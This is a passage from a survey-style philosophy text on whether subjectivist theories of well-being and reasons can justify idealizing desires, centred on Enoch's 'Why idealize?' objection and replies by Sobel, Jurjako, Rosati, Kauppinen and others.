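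The man has no false beliefs, and we can suppose that he has vividly imagined the operation. His preferences on any given day needn't form a cycle either, because he can rank every future operation by how much it will hurt on days other than Tuesday. If coherence requires only a consistent ranking, correcting for incoherence won't remove his indifference. Smith could say that the exception for Tuesdays makes the man's desires less unified, but that would settle the case only if people are required to have unified desires.

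Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) accepts that if someone's attitudes really were coherent in this way, he would have no reason now to care about pain on future Tuesdays. In her view, this seems absurd largely because Parfit's short description lets us imagine somebody like ourselves with one quirk. If we fill in the details consistently, the man turns out to be very alien, and it is much less clear that our own concerns should settle what he has reason to do.

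His preferences may lose him money. Suppose that the mild operation is booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays 1 to have the agonizing operation on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday he cares about that day's pain, so he pays another 1 to switch back. He now has the same booking he started with and 2 less, like the woman who ended up back in flat X. He could prevent this by making Monday's decision irrevocable, but then he would have to have an operation on Tuesday that he will desperately want to avoid.

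This conflict is between his preferences on different days, so it is a reason to correct his indifference only if his later preferences count on Monday. Sobel argues that they do, because we are asking what reasons a person has, and people exist over time, so it would be arbitrary to count only what they care about now. If that is right, the man has a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony, because on Tuesday he will care about it a great deal. The reason still comes from his own concerns, and Sobel doesn't need to claim that the man's preferences on Monday are incoherent.

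## Enoch's objection that idealization has no justification

Most people would agree that the man with the glass of petrol can better judge what is good for him once he knows what is in the glass. David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that subjectivists cannot explain why. He aims the objection at every theory on which idealized responses determine what is valuable, including theories of reasons and of morality. Other philosophers had made similar complaints, but Sobel considers Enoch's version the most fully developed. It also reaches the strongest conclusion, that subjectivists have no good reason to move away from actual desires at all.

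### The watch

Enoch compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure her watch has a charged battery and a clean mechanism. These make the watch more reliable because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads.

Now suppose that the time did depend on the watch, so that the hands pointing to three made it three o'clock. As Enoch puts it, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". The watch could never be slow, so nobody would have the usual reason to charge the battery.

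The man who wants cherry pie doesn't know about his allergy. If the pie is bad for him regardless of what he wants, telling him about the allergy makes his desires a better guide to what is good for him. But a subjectivist thinks that desires ground value, so there seems to be no independent value for better desires to track. It is then unclear why the man has to hear about the allergy before his desire counts.

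We can set out the argument like this:

1. What is good for a person depends on her desires, either actual or idealized. *(This is subjectivism, which Enoch assumes for the sake of argument.)*
2. The considerations that make subjectivism attractive favour actual desires, so a subjectivist who counts idealized desires instead needs a justification.
3. The natural justification is that idealized desires track what is good for her more reliably.
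4. Desires can track only what is the case independently of them.
5. If idealized desires ground what is good for her, then it is not independent of them, and the natural justification fails.
6. No other justification succeeds, unless the theory openly revises ordinary thought about value.
7. So a subjectivist who does not revise ordinary thought has no justification for idealizing.

Enoch also thinks that theories based on actual desires give hopelessly wrong verdicts. Subjectivists must therefore choose between a well-motivated theory that gets the cases wrong and an unmotivated one that does better with them.

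A subjectivist might reply that actual desires can track idealized ones. Suppose the pie is good for the man only if he would want it when informed. Then his present desire may well mislead him, and he should find out about the allergy. This is true, but it assumes that his informed desires set the standard for what is good for him.

Premise 6 is easier to attack. Enoch defends it by examining the justifications he could find and challenging subjectivists to produce another, so one good justification that he missed would defeat the argument. Sobel thinks he has one, namely that idealization gives people an accurate view of what they are choosing.

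### Who can use the watch answer

Anyone who thinks that desires are evidence of an independent good can justify idealization in the way that we justify charging a battery. Pigou, who used people's desires to estimate their states of consciousness, is an example. Suppose a shopper wants a medicine because she has misread the label. Her desire is a poor guide to how she will feel after taking it, so someone with Pigou's view has good reason to discount it. (Economists who treat preferences as evidence of welfare can say the same.)

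The answer also suits someone who thinks that friendship is good for people whether or not they want it. She may believe that people who have had close friends are more likely to want friendship than people who haven't. If so, she should give more weight to the desires of people with that experience, since they are more likely to want what is good for them.

Subjectivists can use the watch answer for a more limited purpose, to justify reflecting on what one already wants. A student may think she wants to be a doctor when she really wants to please her parents. Because her beliefs about what she wants can be wrong, it makes sense for her to spend a quiet month away from home thinking about it. But this only improves her beliefs about her desires, while idealization goes further and replaces the desires themselves.

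### Rawls and the appeal to fairness

Some procedures need idealized conditions even though there is no independently correct answer for them to find. In Rawls's original position, for example, people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls deprives them of this knowledge because it would be unfair if rich people, say, could pick principles that favour the rich. He isn't trying to help them detect principles that are just regardless of what they choose.

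Enoch's objection does not apply to the original position, because Rawls assumes from the start that the procedure should be fair and can then explain each condition by showing how it contributes to fairness. But fairness doesn't justify everything in Rawls that looks like idealization, such as the information he adds in his account of a person's good.

We can also add a purpose to the watch example. Suppose two chess players agree that their game will end when the watch on the table shows nine o'clock. The watch's reading then determines when the game ends, and there is no independent fact about it. The players might still charge the battery first, because they want to play for about an hour and a slow watch would make the game run too long.

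A subjectivist can answer Enoch by saying what purpose idealization serves, but that purpose must not depend on a value that her theory is supposed to explain. If she says that we should consult informed desires because informed people lead better lives, she has assumed an account of what makes a life better. Rawls could assume the value of fairness because he wasn't trying to derive all value from the choices people make in the original position, but a subjectivist who derives all value from desires can't assume any value at the start.

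### Getting the right verdicts

A simpler justification is that idealization gives the right answers about particular cases. It explains why marrying her sweetheart isn't good for the bride and why pineapple may be good for someone who doesn't want it. Enoch accepts, for the sake of argument, that idealized theories give the right answers, or are "extensionally adequate". But he thinks a theory needs further support, because many different theories could give the same answers.

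A theory could hold that something is good for a person if and only if it is on a complete and accurate list of what is good for her. The theory would be right about every case, but being on the list is not what *makes* anything good for her. Similarly, even if informed desires always matched what is good for people, they might not be what makes it good.

Sobel replies that subjectivists are unlikely to have adopted idealization just to get the answers they wanted. A common complaint about full-information theories is that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. Philosophers seeking particular answers would hardly have picked a theory whose verdicts are so hard to discover. He also thinks Enoch should explain why so many good philosophers converged on informed desires if nothing in subjectivism supports them.

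This reply makes deliberate rigging less plausible, but a theorist could still have added idealization to handle a few clear cases, such as the petrol and the cherry pie, without knowing what the theory implied about other cases. In any case, Enoch asks whether idealization has a justification, and philosophers can converge on a theory without having a justification for it.

Enoch makes a concession that helps Sobel more. He allows that if the reasons for being a subjectivist were neutral between actual and idealized desires, the better verdicts of idealized theories would give subjectivists "all the reason you need for idealization". Someone with a reason to tie value to desires of some kind could choose the kind that best fits the cases. Enoch's rejection of this justification therefore depends on premise 2, that the reasons are not neutral.

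### How people justify claims about value

Lewis suggested that idealization matches the way we already think about value. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, assuming this improves our judgment. Someone wondering whether to move to the country might spend a week there in February. Sobel adds that we readily let desires settle matters of taste, where we usually know exactly what the options are like. We give our desires more authority as we get closer to the idealized conditions.

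Enoch thinks that even if this describes our practice correctly, it doesn't support subjectivism. He thinks we ordinarily assume that value is independent of our responses, so the best explanation of why we try to imagine our options fully is that we think this helps us find out which of them is valuable. We may be wrong about that, but our practice presupposes it.

Enoch illustrates this with the analogy of an Ideal Prophet. Suppose the members of a community settle certain questions by asking what a prophet would say under ideal conditions, and accept an answer if and only if they think the Ideal Prophet would give it. They consult him because they think he has special access to a truth that doesn't depend on him, and they care about the conditions because a tired or drunken prophet might get it wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that his giving an answer makes it true.

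The analogy works well against anyone who argues directly from how we justify a claim to what makes it true. It is less clear that we think of every desire as we would a prophet. When a man tastes pineapple to see whether he wants more, he may just be finding out whether he likes it. He needn't suppose that his desire detects a value the pineapple has.

Derek Parfit based a related argument on the same practice. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, quotes its three claims, which in simpler terms are:

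- **Informed subjectivism.** What we have most reason to do is whatever would best fulfil the aims we would have if we knew and had rationally considered all the relevant facts.
- **Advice about deliberation.** Before an important decision, we should try to learn more about the possible outcomes, so that we can form better-informed aims.
- **Reasons from the outcomes.** The outcomes may have intrinsic features that give us reasons to want them or to want to prevent them.

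Parfit argued that the first two claims could be true only if the third were true. He understood the third as a claim about reasons that come from the outcomes themselves, rather than from our attitudes to them, so subjectivists cannot accept it. He concluded that their view is incoherent.

Jurjako replies that subjectivists can accept a modified version of the third claim, on which features of outcomes give us reasons because of facts about us. For example, if a drug has a painful side effect, the patient needs to know this because she would hate the pain. She doesn't have to believe that the pain would give her a reason to avoid it even if she didn't mind it. This reply makes informed subjectivism coherent, but it doesn't yet explain why the attitude she would have after learning about the pain should take priority over her current one.

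### Do people assume that value is independent of them?

Subjectivists can also deny Enoch's claim about what people ordinarily assume. Jurjako explores this reply, and the possibility of revising ordinary thought, in an earlier article on idealization, *Normative Reasons*. In his 2026 paper he appeals to research suggesting that people often don't treat moral questions as having answers independent of what anyone thinks.

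Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that this research shows what Jurjako needs. Experimenters often describe two people who disagree about a moral issue and ask whether both could be right. Participants who say yes may have different situations in mind, such as one where lying is wrong and another where it is permissible. Someone who believes that moral facts are entirely independent of us could give the same answer. Sun also notes that participants are more likely to say somebody must be mistaken when the issue is a serious wrong, such as selling children, although a wrong's seriousness has no bearing on whether its wrongness is independent of us.

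Jurjako answers that he only needs the results to be neutral, because neutral results don't support Enoch's claim that our practice presupposes independent value. This seems right, but neutral results don't refute the claim either.

Another limit is that these studies are about moral disagreement, and morality may be a special case. Someone could believe that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it and also believe that pineapple is good for people only if they like it. The results therefore don't show what people assume about the examples in this debate, such as pineapple, a career or a marriage.

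### Revising ordinary thought

A subjectivist can instead admit that ordinary thought about value falsely assumes that there are independent facts about value. She might still say that we should keep as much of our practice as we can. We could go on gathering information and imagining our options before deciding what is good for us, and give up only the belief that this helps us track such facts.

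Enoch concedes that such a view escapes his objection, because his argument from the Ideal Prophet relies on what we presuppose when we justify claims about value, and the revisionist rejects that presupposition. He says that she is better placed to base idealization on our practice, not that her theory has no other problems. His official conclusion is therefore that idealization is objectionably ad hoc in non-revisionary theories of this kind.

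Sobel observes that this concession weakens the conclusion considerably, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all meant their theories to be revisionary. He also uses the concession to reply to Enoch's argument about ordinary practice. Even if Enoch is right about what people now assume, a subjectivist can keep the practice and replace the assumption.

Jurjako compares this with colour. He cites an influential argument that the science of vision gives us reason to define colours by how they look to perceivers. This would revise the common view that grass is green regardless of how anyone sees it. On a simple version of the definition, something is green if it looks green to an ordinary perceiver in normal light. People could still be wrong about colours, for instance in a shop with coloured lamps. So the definition favours some responses over others without assuming that colours are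 independent of all of them.

However, "normal" light is roughly the light in which we usually see things, whereas hardly anybody is ever fully informed. The comparison shows that a theory can base a property on our responses without counting all of them, but not that the idealized responses are the ones we should count.

The same problem affects Jurjako's more general justification. He argues that idealization is legitimate if it lets us distinguish what really gives us reasons from what merely appears to. A theory should allow for this distinction, because it is hard to believe that nobody could ever be wrong about her reasons. But a theory that privileged the desires people have on Tuesdays would allow for it too, since a person could be wrong on Friday about what she had wanted on Tuesday. So would an actual-desire theory, since people can misjudge what they want or what would satisfy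 them.

Sun has a different worry about revision. We shouldn't revise a way of talking so much that we no longer have a reason to talk that way. He suggests that we use the concept of a moral reason because some things seem to matter regardless of what we care about. He asks why we should redefine moral reasons, instead of giving up the concept, if we become convinced that nothing matters in that way. Attila Tanyi, another of Jurjako's critics, makes a similar point by comparing reasons with colours. We can change our minds about what colours are without losing anything very important, but reasons that depend on us might no longer be reasons at all.

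Jurjako thinks moral practice would survive, because rules about how to treat one another are useful to social creatures like us. He may be right, and in any case Sun's worry has less force for well-being than for morality. When we ask what would be good for a friend, we usually want to help her, and we would still want to if we came to believe that what is good for her depends on what she wants.

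### Are actual desires the default?

Much of Enoch's argument depends on premise 2, that the motives for subjectivism favour actual desires. He supports it with Railton's requirement about alienation and Williams's link between reasons and motivation.

Railton thought that anything intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what he would find compelling or attractive. Otherwise, he wrote, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". This requirement would count against a theory that implied chess was good for someone who would be bored by it however well he came to know it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, says that many philosophers think there is something right in Railton's idea but disagree about what exactly he required.

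Enoch takes the requirement to be about people as they are. What is good for me has to suit *me*, and it may not help that it would suit my ideal advisor. He reads Williams similarly. Williams held that a person's reasons must be able to explain what she does, and Enoch points out that the behaviour to be explained is that of actual people.

Enoch also argues that no subjectivist would idealize if a theory based on actual desires gave the right verdicts. He concludes that subjectivists start from actual desires and idealize only to correct the theory's wrong verdicts.

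This argument doesn't seem strong enough. Scientists would also drop a complicated theory if a simpler one fitted the evidence equally well, but that doesn't make the complications ad hoc when the simpler theory fails. Subjectivists might prefer actual desires only because a theory without idealizing conditions is simpler. We need to examine whether the ideas of Railton and Williams support using actual desires.

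### Alienation and motivation

Sobel argues that neither idea favours uninformed desires. Railton and Williams both gave informed desires authority over uninformed ones, so Enoch has to claim that they misunderstood what their own starting points required.

Railton's requirement concerns what a person *would* find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Sobel thinks this is the more plausible requirement. If a man would love butter pecan ice cream but has never tried it, it already suits him, though he doesn't yet want it. When parents tell a child to try something because she might like it, they are appealing to her own tastes. Most of us are happy to ask local people where to eat in an unfamiliar town, and it would be strange to refuse because their answers might give us new desires.

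These examples suggest that an informed desire is connected to the actual person through a disposition he already has. The man has the same taste buds before and after he tries the ice cream, and they explain why he would want more. He is already disposed to like it, even though he lacks the desire, so a good that depends on this disposition needn't be alien to him.

Williams's view gives Enoch even less support. Williams required only that a reason be *able* to motivate someone, because he wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by reasons they have. The man with the petrol has a reason to put down the glass. Nothing is moving him to do so, but he would be moved if he knew what was in it.

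One could defend Enoch by distinguishing means from ends. Information about the petrol only helps the man get what he already wants, whereas idealization may also change what a person wants for its own sake. Perhaps a subjectivist needs a special justification only for the second use of information. Hubin's restriction to actual intrinsic desires fits this approach.

Enoch doesn't accept this defence. He demands a justification for Hubin's restriction, and also for the one proposed by Robert Noggle, who gives priority to desires that people identify with more strongly. He allows that Hubin and Noggle may have an answer, but thinks they face a challenge "exactly analogous" to the one idealizers face.

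Sobel infers that Enoch's default must be to count *all* actual desires, including instrumental desires, uninformed desires and desires the person wishes she didn't have. Counting all of them undermines the argument from alienation. A reluctant addict feels alienated from his craving for the drug, even though it is an actual desire. If the point of counting actual desires is to keep a person's good from being alien to her, it makes no sense to include the desires she finds most alien. It would be more natural to leave out the craving and include the ice cream.

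Enoch was not persuaded. In the abstract of his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he repeats that philosophers who base normative facts on our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. Sobel could accept this and still deny that counting them all is the natural starting point. Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that the core idea of subjectivism requires us to idealize people's attitudes, though not in the usual way.

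Sobel's case is strongest for modest corrections. He says that people are *typically* not alienated from the desires they would have if they were better informed, which is plausible for a restaurant recommendation or a new flavour of ice cream. Rosati's objection concerned more extreme changes, such as gaining an empathy that the actual person lacks. Railton's requirement may therefore favour a person's actual desires over those of her fully informed self, even if it doesn't favour them over the desires she would have after learning a few facts.

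Given Enoch's concession about neutrality, Sobel needs to show only that subjectivism starts out neutral between informed and actual desires, and that the informed ones give better verdicts. But Enoch granted the better verdicts only for the sake of argument, and informed desires aren't guaranteed to give them. The man who stops wanting to go to dinner parties after vividly picturing his friends' digestion is better informed than he was, but his old desire still seems the better guide to how he should spend the evening.

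## Justifications that start from the agent's own desires

If subjectivism starts out neutral between actual and informed desires, a subjectivist is free to idealize, but she still has to explain why informed desires deserve special authority. Several philosophers have looked for an explanation in what it is for an agent to want something, or in what the agent already cares about.

### The ice-cream test

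Sobel asks us to imagine a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers would have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she was about equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste didn't always spoil the same flavour. They could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody involved knew which answer to hope for.

Suppose someone ranks lemon ice cream last when she tries it just after brushing her teeth, and first when she tries it an hour later. We can throw out the earlier ranking because the toothpaste kept her from finding out what lemon ice cream is like. We don't have to believe that lemon is the best flavour regardless of what she likes.

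Arthur Ripstein argued that there are many ways to idealize, and that a theorist can choose between them only by their results. Judging the results would require an independent standard of practical reason. But the people running the ice-cream test can defend each of its conditions without looking at the results.

Sobel agrees with Enoch that idealization helps us grasp existing facts, but he thinks these are facts about what an option would be like, including how it would feel, rather than facts about its value. A subjectivist can therefore say that the taster's informed desire tracks what lemon ice cream tastes like and also makes the ice cream good for her.

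A referee for Sobel's article pointed out a possible weakness in the example. The taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so she learns from the test only how to satisfy that desire. The example doesn't show that an accurate understanding should also govern what people want for its own sake.

### Really wanting something

Sobel's argument for that further claim runs roughly as follows:

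1. If subjectivism is true, X is good for A because A wants X.
2. We therefore need to distinguish cases in which A really wants X from cases in which she only thinks she does.
3. If A wants X only because she has a mistaken picture of it, her desire doesn't respond to what X is really like.
4. If her desire arises or survives when she has an accurate picture, it does respond to what X is like, and is more genuinely a desire for X.
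5. So desires of this second kind should determine what is good for A.

People do talk this way, and after a miserable year the bride might say that she never really wanted to marry her sweetheart. But Sobel grants that in an ordinary sense she did want to marry him, which seems right. Someone who admires a novelist without knowing that she plagiarized her books still admires her. So "really wanting X" must mean more than desiring X.

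Saying that A "really" wants X could mean that she would want X if she had an accurate picture of it. Whether she would is a psychological fact, and the claim assumes no hidden ideal. But Enoch asks why this fact should matter more than what she wants now, and calling her informed desires the real ones doesn't answer that question.

Sobel argues that informed desires have a virtue as desires, whether or not they match our intuitions about what benefits people. He adds that favouring desires that are less genuinely for their objects would look ad hoc. That is true, but a subjectivist could also ignore the difference. Accuracy is plainly a virtue in beliefs, because a belief is supposed to be true. Desires don't describe anything, so it is less obvious that responding to the facts makes them better, and anyone who says it does has introduced an ideal.

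The ideal that desires should rest on an accurate picture of their objects is modest, since it doesn't specify what anybody should want. It also suits subjectivism better than some alternatives, such as favouring desires that last a long time. Subjectivists think a thing is good for someone because of how she is disposed towards that thing, and a mistaken picture of it interferes with that relation in a way that a short-lived desire doesn't. "Really wanting" therefore seems to combine a fact about desire with this ideal, which a subjectivist has some reason to accept but could reject without contradicting herself.

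The argument supports discounting desires better than it supports adding them. Sobel's wording covers desires that someone would form if he had accurate information, but it is a stretch to say that someone who has never wanted pineapple really wants it. To count pineapple as good for him, we also need the idea that it already suits his tastes.

Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast. His example of the first kisses therefore limits what he can justify. The argument supports showing the would-be hermit what solitude is like, if a few months alone can do that, but it doesn't support relying on an advisor who has experienced every possible life, if no such advisor is possible.

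### Desires that reason has shaped

Sobel mentions a second argument, in the spirit of Hume, but does not rely on it:

1. Reason's job is to discover what is true and what is false.
2. Desires are not attempts to describe the world, so they cannot be true or false.
3. Reason can still influence desires by supplying the facts in light of which we form them.
4. If someone forms her desires with complete and accurate information, reason has influenced them as far as it can, and she is more rational than she would be if she formed them in ignorance.
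5. It isn't ad hoc to give authority to the desires a person would have if she were more rational.

This argument calls for more information than the previous one, because a new true belief might make someone more rational even if it has nothing to do with her options. That makes the argument vulnerable to cases where learning a fact changes someone's desires for no good reason. Donald Hubin, quoted in Reitsma's *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (2026), imagines someone who becomes vividly aware of some facts about number theory and as a result wants to put pebbles in his navel. The awareness affects him physiologically, in a way unrelated to the content of the facts. He is better informed than before, but it would be very strange to conclude that putting pebbles in his navel is good for him.

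A defender of the Humean argument could require that the content of the facts explain the new desire, but she would then need to say which facts bear on which desires. The argument from an accurate picture provides an answer. Number theory doesn't bear on a desire to have pebbles in one's navel, because it is not part of what having them there would be like.

Hallvard Lillehammer objected that this kind of justification relies on normative notions. If "more rational" means that a person's desires are more worth following, the argument presupposes what it was supposed to explain. If "more rational" means only that she has more true beliefs, the argument doesn't explain why her desires should have more authority. According to Sobel, Lillehammer concludes that the argument cannot completely vindicate subjectivists who want a theory with modest metaphysical commitments. The objection is less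 of a problem for someone who wants to explain only well-being and is willing to take rationality for granted.

### An interest in being informed

Williams held in "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1995) that any rational deliberator has "a general interest in being factually informed" (quoted by Sobel). If so, correcting a person's false beliefs before saying what she has reason to do serves an interest of her own. This could explain why a theory of reasons may add the fact about the petrol but not a concern for morality, since a person can deliberate perfectly well without caring about morality.

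Most people want to be informed because it helps them get other things they want, and that interest extends only to information that helps. Suppose a man wants to live on a remote island he has seen in a film, and wants this for its own sake rather than for the sunshine or the company. It actually rains there for most of the year, and the neighbours keep to themselves. He wants the correct ferry times, but he doesn't care whether the film was accurate and refuses to read about the place.

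If Williams's premise is a claim about human psychology, this man looks like a counterexample. Williams could protect the premise by saying that such a man isn't a rational deliberator, but the correction would then rest on a standard of rationality that the man doesn't care about. Williams's argument would then resemble the Humean one.

The argument also has a gap when applied to people who do want to be informed. A woman who enjoys cheap wine may want to learn about wine, knowing that experts can't enjoy what she drinks now. Her interest gives her a reason to take a course, but it doesn't follow that her tastes after the course determine what is good for her tonight. A person's other interests may also outweigh her interest in being informed, as they presumably do for the poet who would be mortified to learn how ordinary her poems are. Sobel rejected Williams's justification too, in an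 earlier article.

### Standards that the person accepts

In 1996 Rosati proposed a theory that leaves the choice of ideal conditions to the person. As Sobel describes her "two-tier internalism", it looks to the desires we would have under conditions that we ourselves find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. We therefore have to ask two questions about someone:

1. When she is sober and aware, which conditions does she trust for deciding what is good for her?
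2. What would she want under those conditions?

The answers vary from person to person. If the woman with the three flats endorses transitivity, her own standard gives her a reason to break the cycle in her preferences. The woman who lacks empathy need not defer to an advisor who feels what her friends feel, unless she thinks that empathy would improve her judgment.

The man who wants to live on the island may admit, in a sober moment, that he would trust his judgment more after a visit. His own standard then counts against his present desire, even if he can't be bothered to go. If he still trusts the desire he formed by daydreaming, it needs no correction under this theory. This is consistent with subjectivism, but we would also have to accept the standard of someone who soberly trusts only the desires she has on Tuesdays.

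The first question is harder to justify than it looks, because being sober and aware is already a mild idealization. We can't defend it just by saying the person accepts it, since her answer may depend on whether she is drunk when we ask. Enoch could ask why her sober standards count for more than her drunken ones. Few people would dispute that they do, but subjectivists still need to explain why. Sobel would resist Rosati's proposal, although he thinks it does better than counting all of a person's actual desires at keeping her good from being alien to her.

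Sobel's argument and the Humean one, unlike Williams's, apply to the man whether or not he cares about accuracy. A theory of what is good for people doesn't normally need their agreement to its conditions, even if they object that it imposes a standard on them. An actual-desire theory, for example, counts a person's present desires even if she distrusts them and would rather they weren't counted. The man can reasonably demand that his good have some connection with what he would find attractive. An informed-desire theory meets this demand because it counts the desires he himself would have if he were informed.

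### Correcting what causes trouble

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, justifies idealization by the practical problems it solves. If we acted on our immediate attitudes, we would often end up with things we don't want, such as ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage. A thirsty person, for example, might pick a drink that doesn't quench her thirst. To avoid such results, people learn to gather information, consider how their actions will affect the satisfaction of their later desires, and try to make their desires coherent. Kauppinen defines the prudential point of view by taking these habits to the limit. The habits are useful even if there is no independent value to detect.

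This justification can apply to the man who wants to live on the island, even though he doesn't care about accuracy. His desire has caused a problem by his own standards if the rain makes him miserable and he longs to leave, but not if he turns out to like the rain.

Kauppinen objects that Sobel's justification covers at most one aspect of a theory of well-being and can't extend to moral or aesthetic value. His own account, which he takes from Hume and Adam Smith, matches different ideal points of view to different problems. People who follow only their partial sympathies come into conflict, so we rely on an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator for moral evaluation. We rely on experienced and unprejudiced critics to avoid boredom and find more pleasure in art. We consult a person's own ideal advisor about what is good for her, because people's situations and desires differ.

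Kauppinen uses this to defend the view that something is admirable if it is fitting to admire it, desirable if it is fitting to desire it, and so on. Such a view has to explain what "fitting" means. Kauppinen imagines that his sincerely admiring Kim Jong-un would save a hundred dissidents. It would then be good for him to admire Kim, but Kim still wouldn't be admirable. He argues that this is because admiration disposes us to imitate people, and no impartial spectator would endorse successfully imitating Kim. His other example is a pop star, Lady Giga, who dresses inventively and is mean to her assistants. Good critics would endorse admiring her and impartial spectators would not, so admiring her is aesthetically fitting but morally unfitting. Similarly, the ideal advisor of Harsanyi's malicious man might endorse the man's preference for hurting someone even though no impartial spectator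 would.

But the appeal to practical problems may not justify idealizing all the way to full information. The poet has no problem until she learns the truth about her talent, and the man who vividly pictures his friends' digestion no longer enjoys dinner with them. If we gather information to avoid practical problems, we should stop when learning more would create them. Kauppinen considers a related worry, that the moral point of view might be boring, and answers that boredom is a matter for aesthetic evaluation. He can't give the same kind of answer here, because the poet's disappointment and the spoiled dinners are both matters of prudence.

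Enoch could also use this account against subjectivism. Kauppinen says that desires based on poor acquaintance lead to choices that "do not satisfy for very long". Perhaps, then, lasting satisfaction is what is good for people, and informed desires merely track it. Kauppinen could reply that we adopt the advisor's point of view as our standard to avoid trouble, and that the standard then determines what is good, as the watch determined when the chess players' game ended.

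The justifications also differ in the defects they allow a subjectivist to correct:

| Reason for idealizing | False belief about the thing wanted | Lack of experience of it | Cycle of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate picture of the option | Yes | Yes | Only if a mistaken picture causes the cycle |
| The influence of reason | Yes | If what an experience is like counts as a fact | Only with a further premise about consistency |
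| An interest in being informed | Yes, for those who have the interest | If the interest extends to experience | Only with a separate interest in coherence |
| Standards the person accepts | If she trusts her judgment more without it | If she trusts experience | If she endorses transitivity |
| Avoiding practical problems | If it leads to trouble | If it leads to trouble | If it leads to trouble |

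The woman with the three flats already has an accurate picture of each, so Sobel's argument gives no reason to correct her cyclic preferences. A subjectivist who accepts only that argument needs a separate one for requiring coherence.

Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. The proposals above use it in more than one. Sobel uses it to separate desires that respond to their objects from desires that don't. Rosati uses it first to discover which standards a person accepts, and then to discover what she would want by those standards. A justification for one use may not apply to another. For example, we may need someone to be sober before we ask which conditions she trusts, but it doesn't follow that she needs full information before we ask what she wants.

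### Colours, reasons and a simpler theory

In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro criticizes Michael Smith's theory, but his objection also raises a difficulty for comparisons between reasons and colours like the one Jurjako uses to defend idealization. Jaffro says that when we perceive a colour, we respond to an object's disposition to produce that perception, whereas a responsible agent appreciates values and reasons in light of many moral considerations. If he is right, judging that something is morally desirable is more like reaching a verdict than like seeing green. The objection is weak against the pineapple case, because tasting a fruit and wanting more is about as close to seeing a colour as a response to value can be. The comparison with colour is less helpful for choosing a marriage or a career, which involves weighing many considerations.

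Reitsma questions whether Jurjako needs to idealize anyone's desires. Jurjako was worried that the man holding the petrol seems to have both a decisive reason to drink it and a decisive reason not to. Reitsma thinks a simpler subjectivism can handle this by distinguishing, much as Parfit did, how well the man has reasoned from what it is advisable for him to do given the facts and what he actually wants. A traveller in a hurry may take the shortest road, blamelessly unaware that it is flooded. He has reasoned impeccably, but taking the longer road would have been advisable. We can say both things without imagining what he would want if he knew about the flood.

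Reitsma also criticizes Jurjako for writing that the primary role of idealization is "to enhance our epistemic standpoint". Better information helps us find out what is advisable, but it doesn't follow that an imagined process of becoming informed makes it advisable. This criticism closely resembles Enoch's point about the watch.

Idealization can also introduce desires that seem irrelevant. Reitsma imagines that the man is so spooked by the thought of a dishonest waiter that he never wants to order a drink in a bar again. He actually wants a gin and tonic, and it is odd to let this imagined fright determine whether he has reason to get one.

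These are good reasons not to idealize anyone in the petrol case, but the simpler theory corrects only mistakes about means. On that theory, if the would-be hermit wants solitude for its own sake, he has a reason to live alone however little he knows about what it would be like. Someone who thinks his ignorance matters will need one of the other justifications.

### Starting from values

Valerie Tiberius takes a different approach, starting from a person's values. *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes her value fulfilment theory as the view that our lives go well to the extent that we fulfil our values over the long term. The review classifies the theory as a form of subjectivism because it implies that something can be good for me only if I can see it as good for me.

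Tiberius and Jason Raibley develop a theory of this kind in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026). According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, they propose that the most essential component of well-being is having personal values and realizing them through one's own agency.

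If what is good for someone depends on whether she fulfils her values, we can recognize some of her mistakes without asking what she would want if she were informed. A bride who values a loving marriage will not get one from a husband who despises her, whatever she believes. The man who wants to live on the island may value quiet and independence, and we can ask whether he would find them there, even if he never considers the question. The would-be hermit is still a difficult case, because he may value solitude itself without knowing what it is like. If he would stop valuing it after a winter alone, we still have to decide whether his present attitude or the one he would have then determines what is good for him.

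## Theories that count only actual desires

Subjectivists who reject idealization rely on the restriction to intrinsic desires and on desires that people come to have later. If the would-be hermit moves to a cabin and can't stand it by spring, he will then actually want to leave. When we assess whether solitude is good for him, we can count that later desire without imagining what he would want now if he knew solitude better.

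### Leaving out the means

A blog post, *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), gives a simple argument for counting only what people want for its own sake. A prisoner wants to escape and believes that a hacksaw would help. There are three possible outcomes:

1. He gets a hacksaw, but it proves useless and he stays in prison.
2. He gets a hacksaw and escapes.
3. He escapes without needing a hacksaw.

According to the post, the prisoner gets all he wants in the second and third outcomes, and nothing he really wants in the first. If his desire for the hacksaw counted separately, the second outcome would be better for him than the third, and in the first the hacksaw would be some consolation for staying in prison.

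Donald Hubin relied on the same restriction in "Hypothetical Motivation" (1996), an article about reasons for action. In a later paper, "Desires, Whims and Values", he calls his position neo-Humeanism because philosophers disagree about whether Hume had a theory of reasons. On this view, the man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink what is in the glass, since he never wanted to drink it for its own sake.

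Hubin also had an answer to cases like the bride's. According to Sobel, Hubin held that when someone is disappointed by getting what she thought she wanted, her disappointment is evidence that she never intrinsically desired it, but doesn't ground anything. If the bride is miserable, perhaps she wanted a happy marriage to her sweetheart and never got one.

Disappointment can have other causes, though. A runner who has trained for years may feel flat the day after his marathon, perhaps because he wanted to finish for its own sake and lost interest once he had done it. Hubin can accept that disappointment is a fallible sign, but then he needs another way to find out what the bride wanted.

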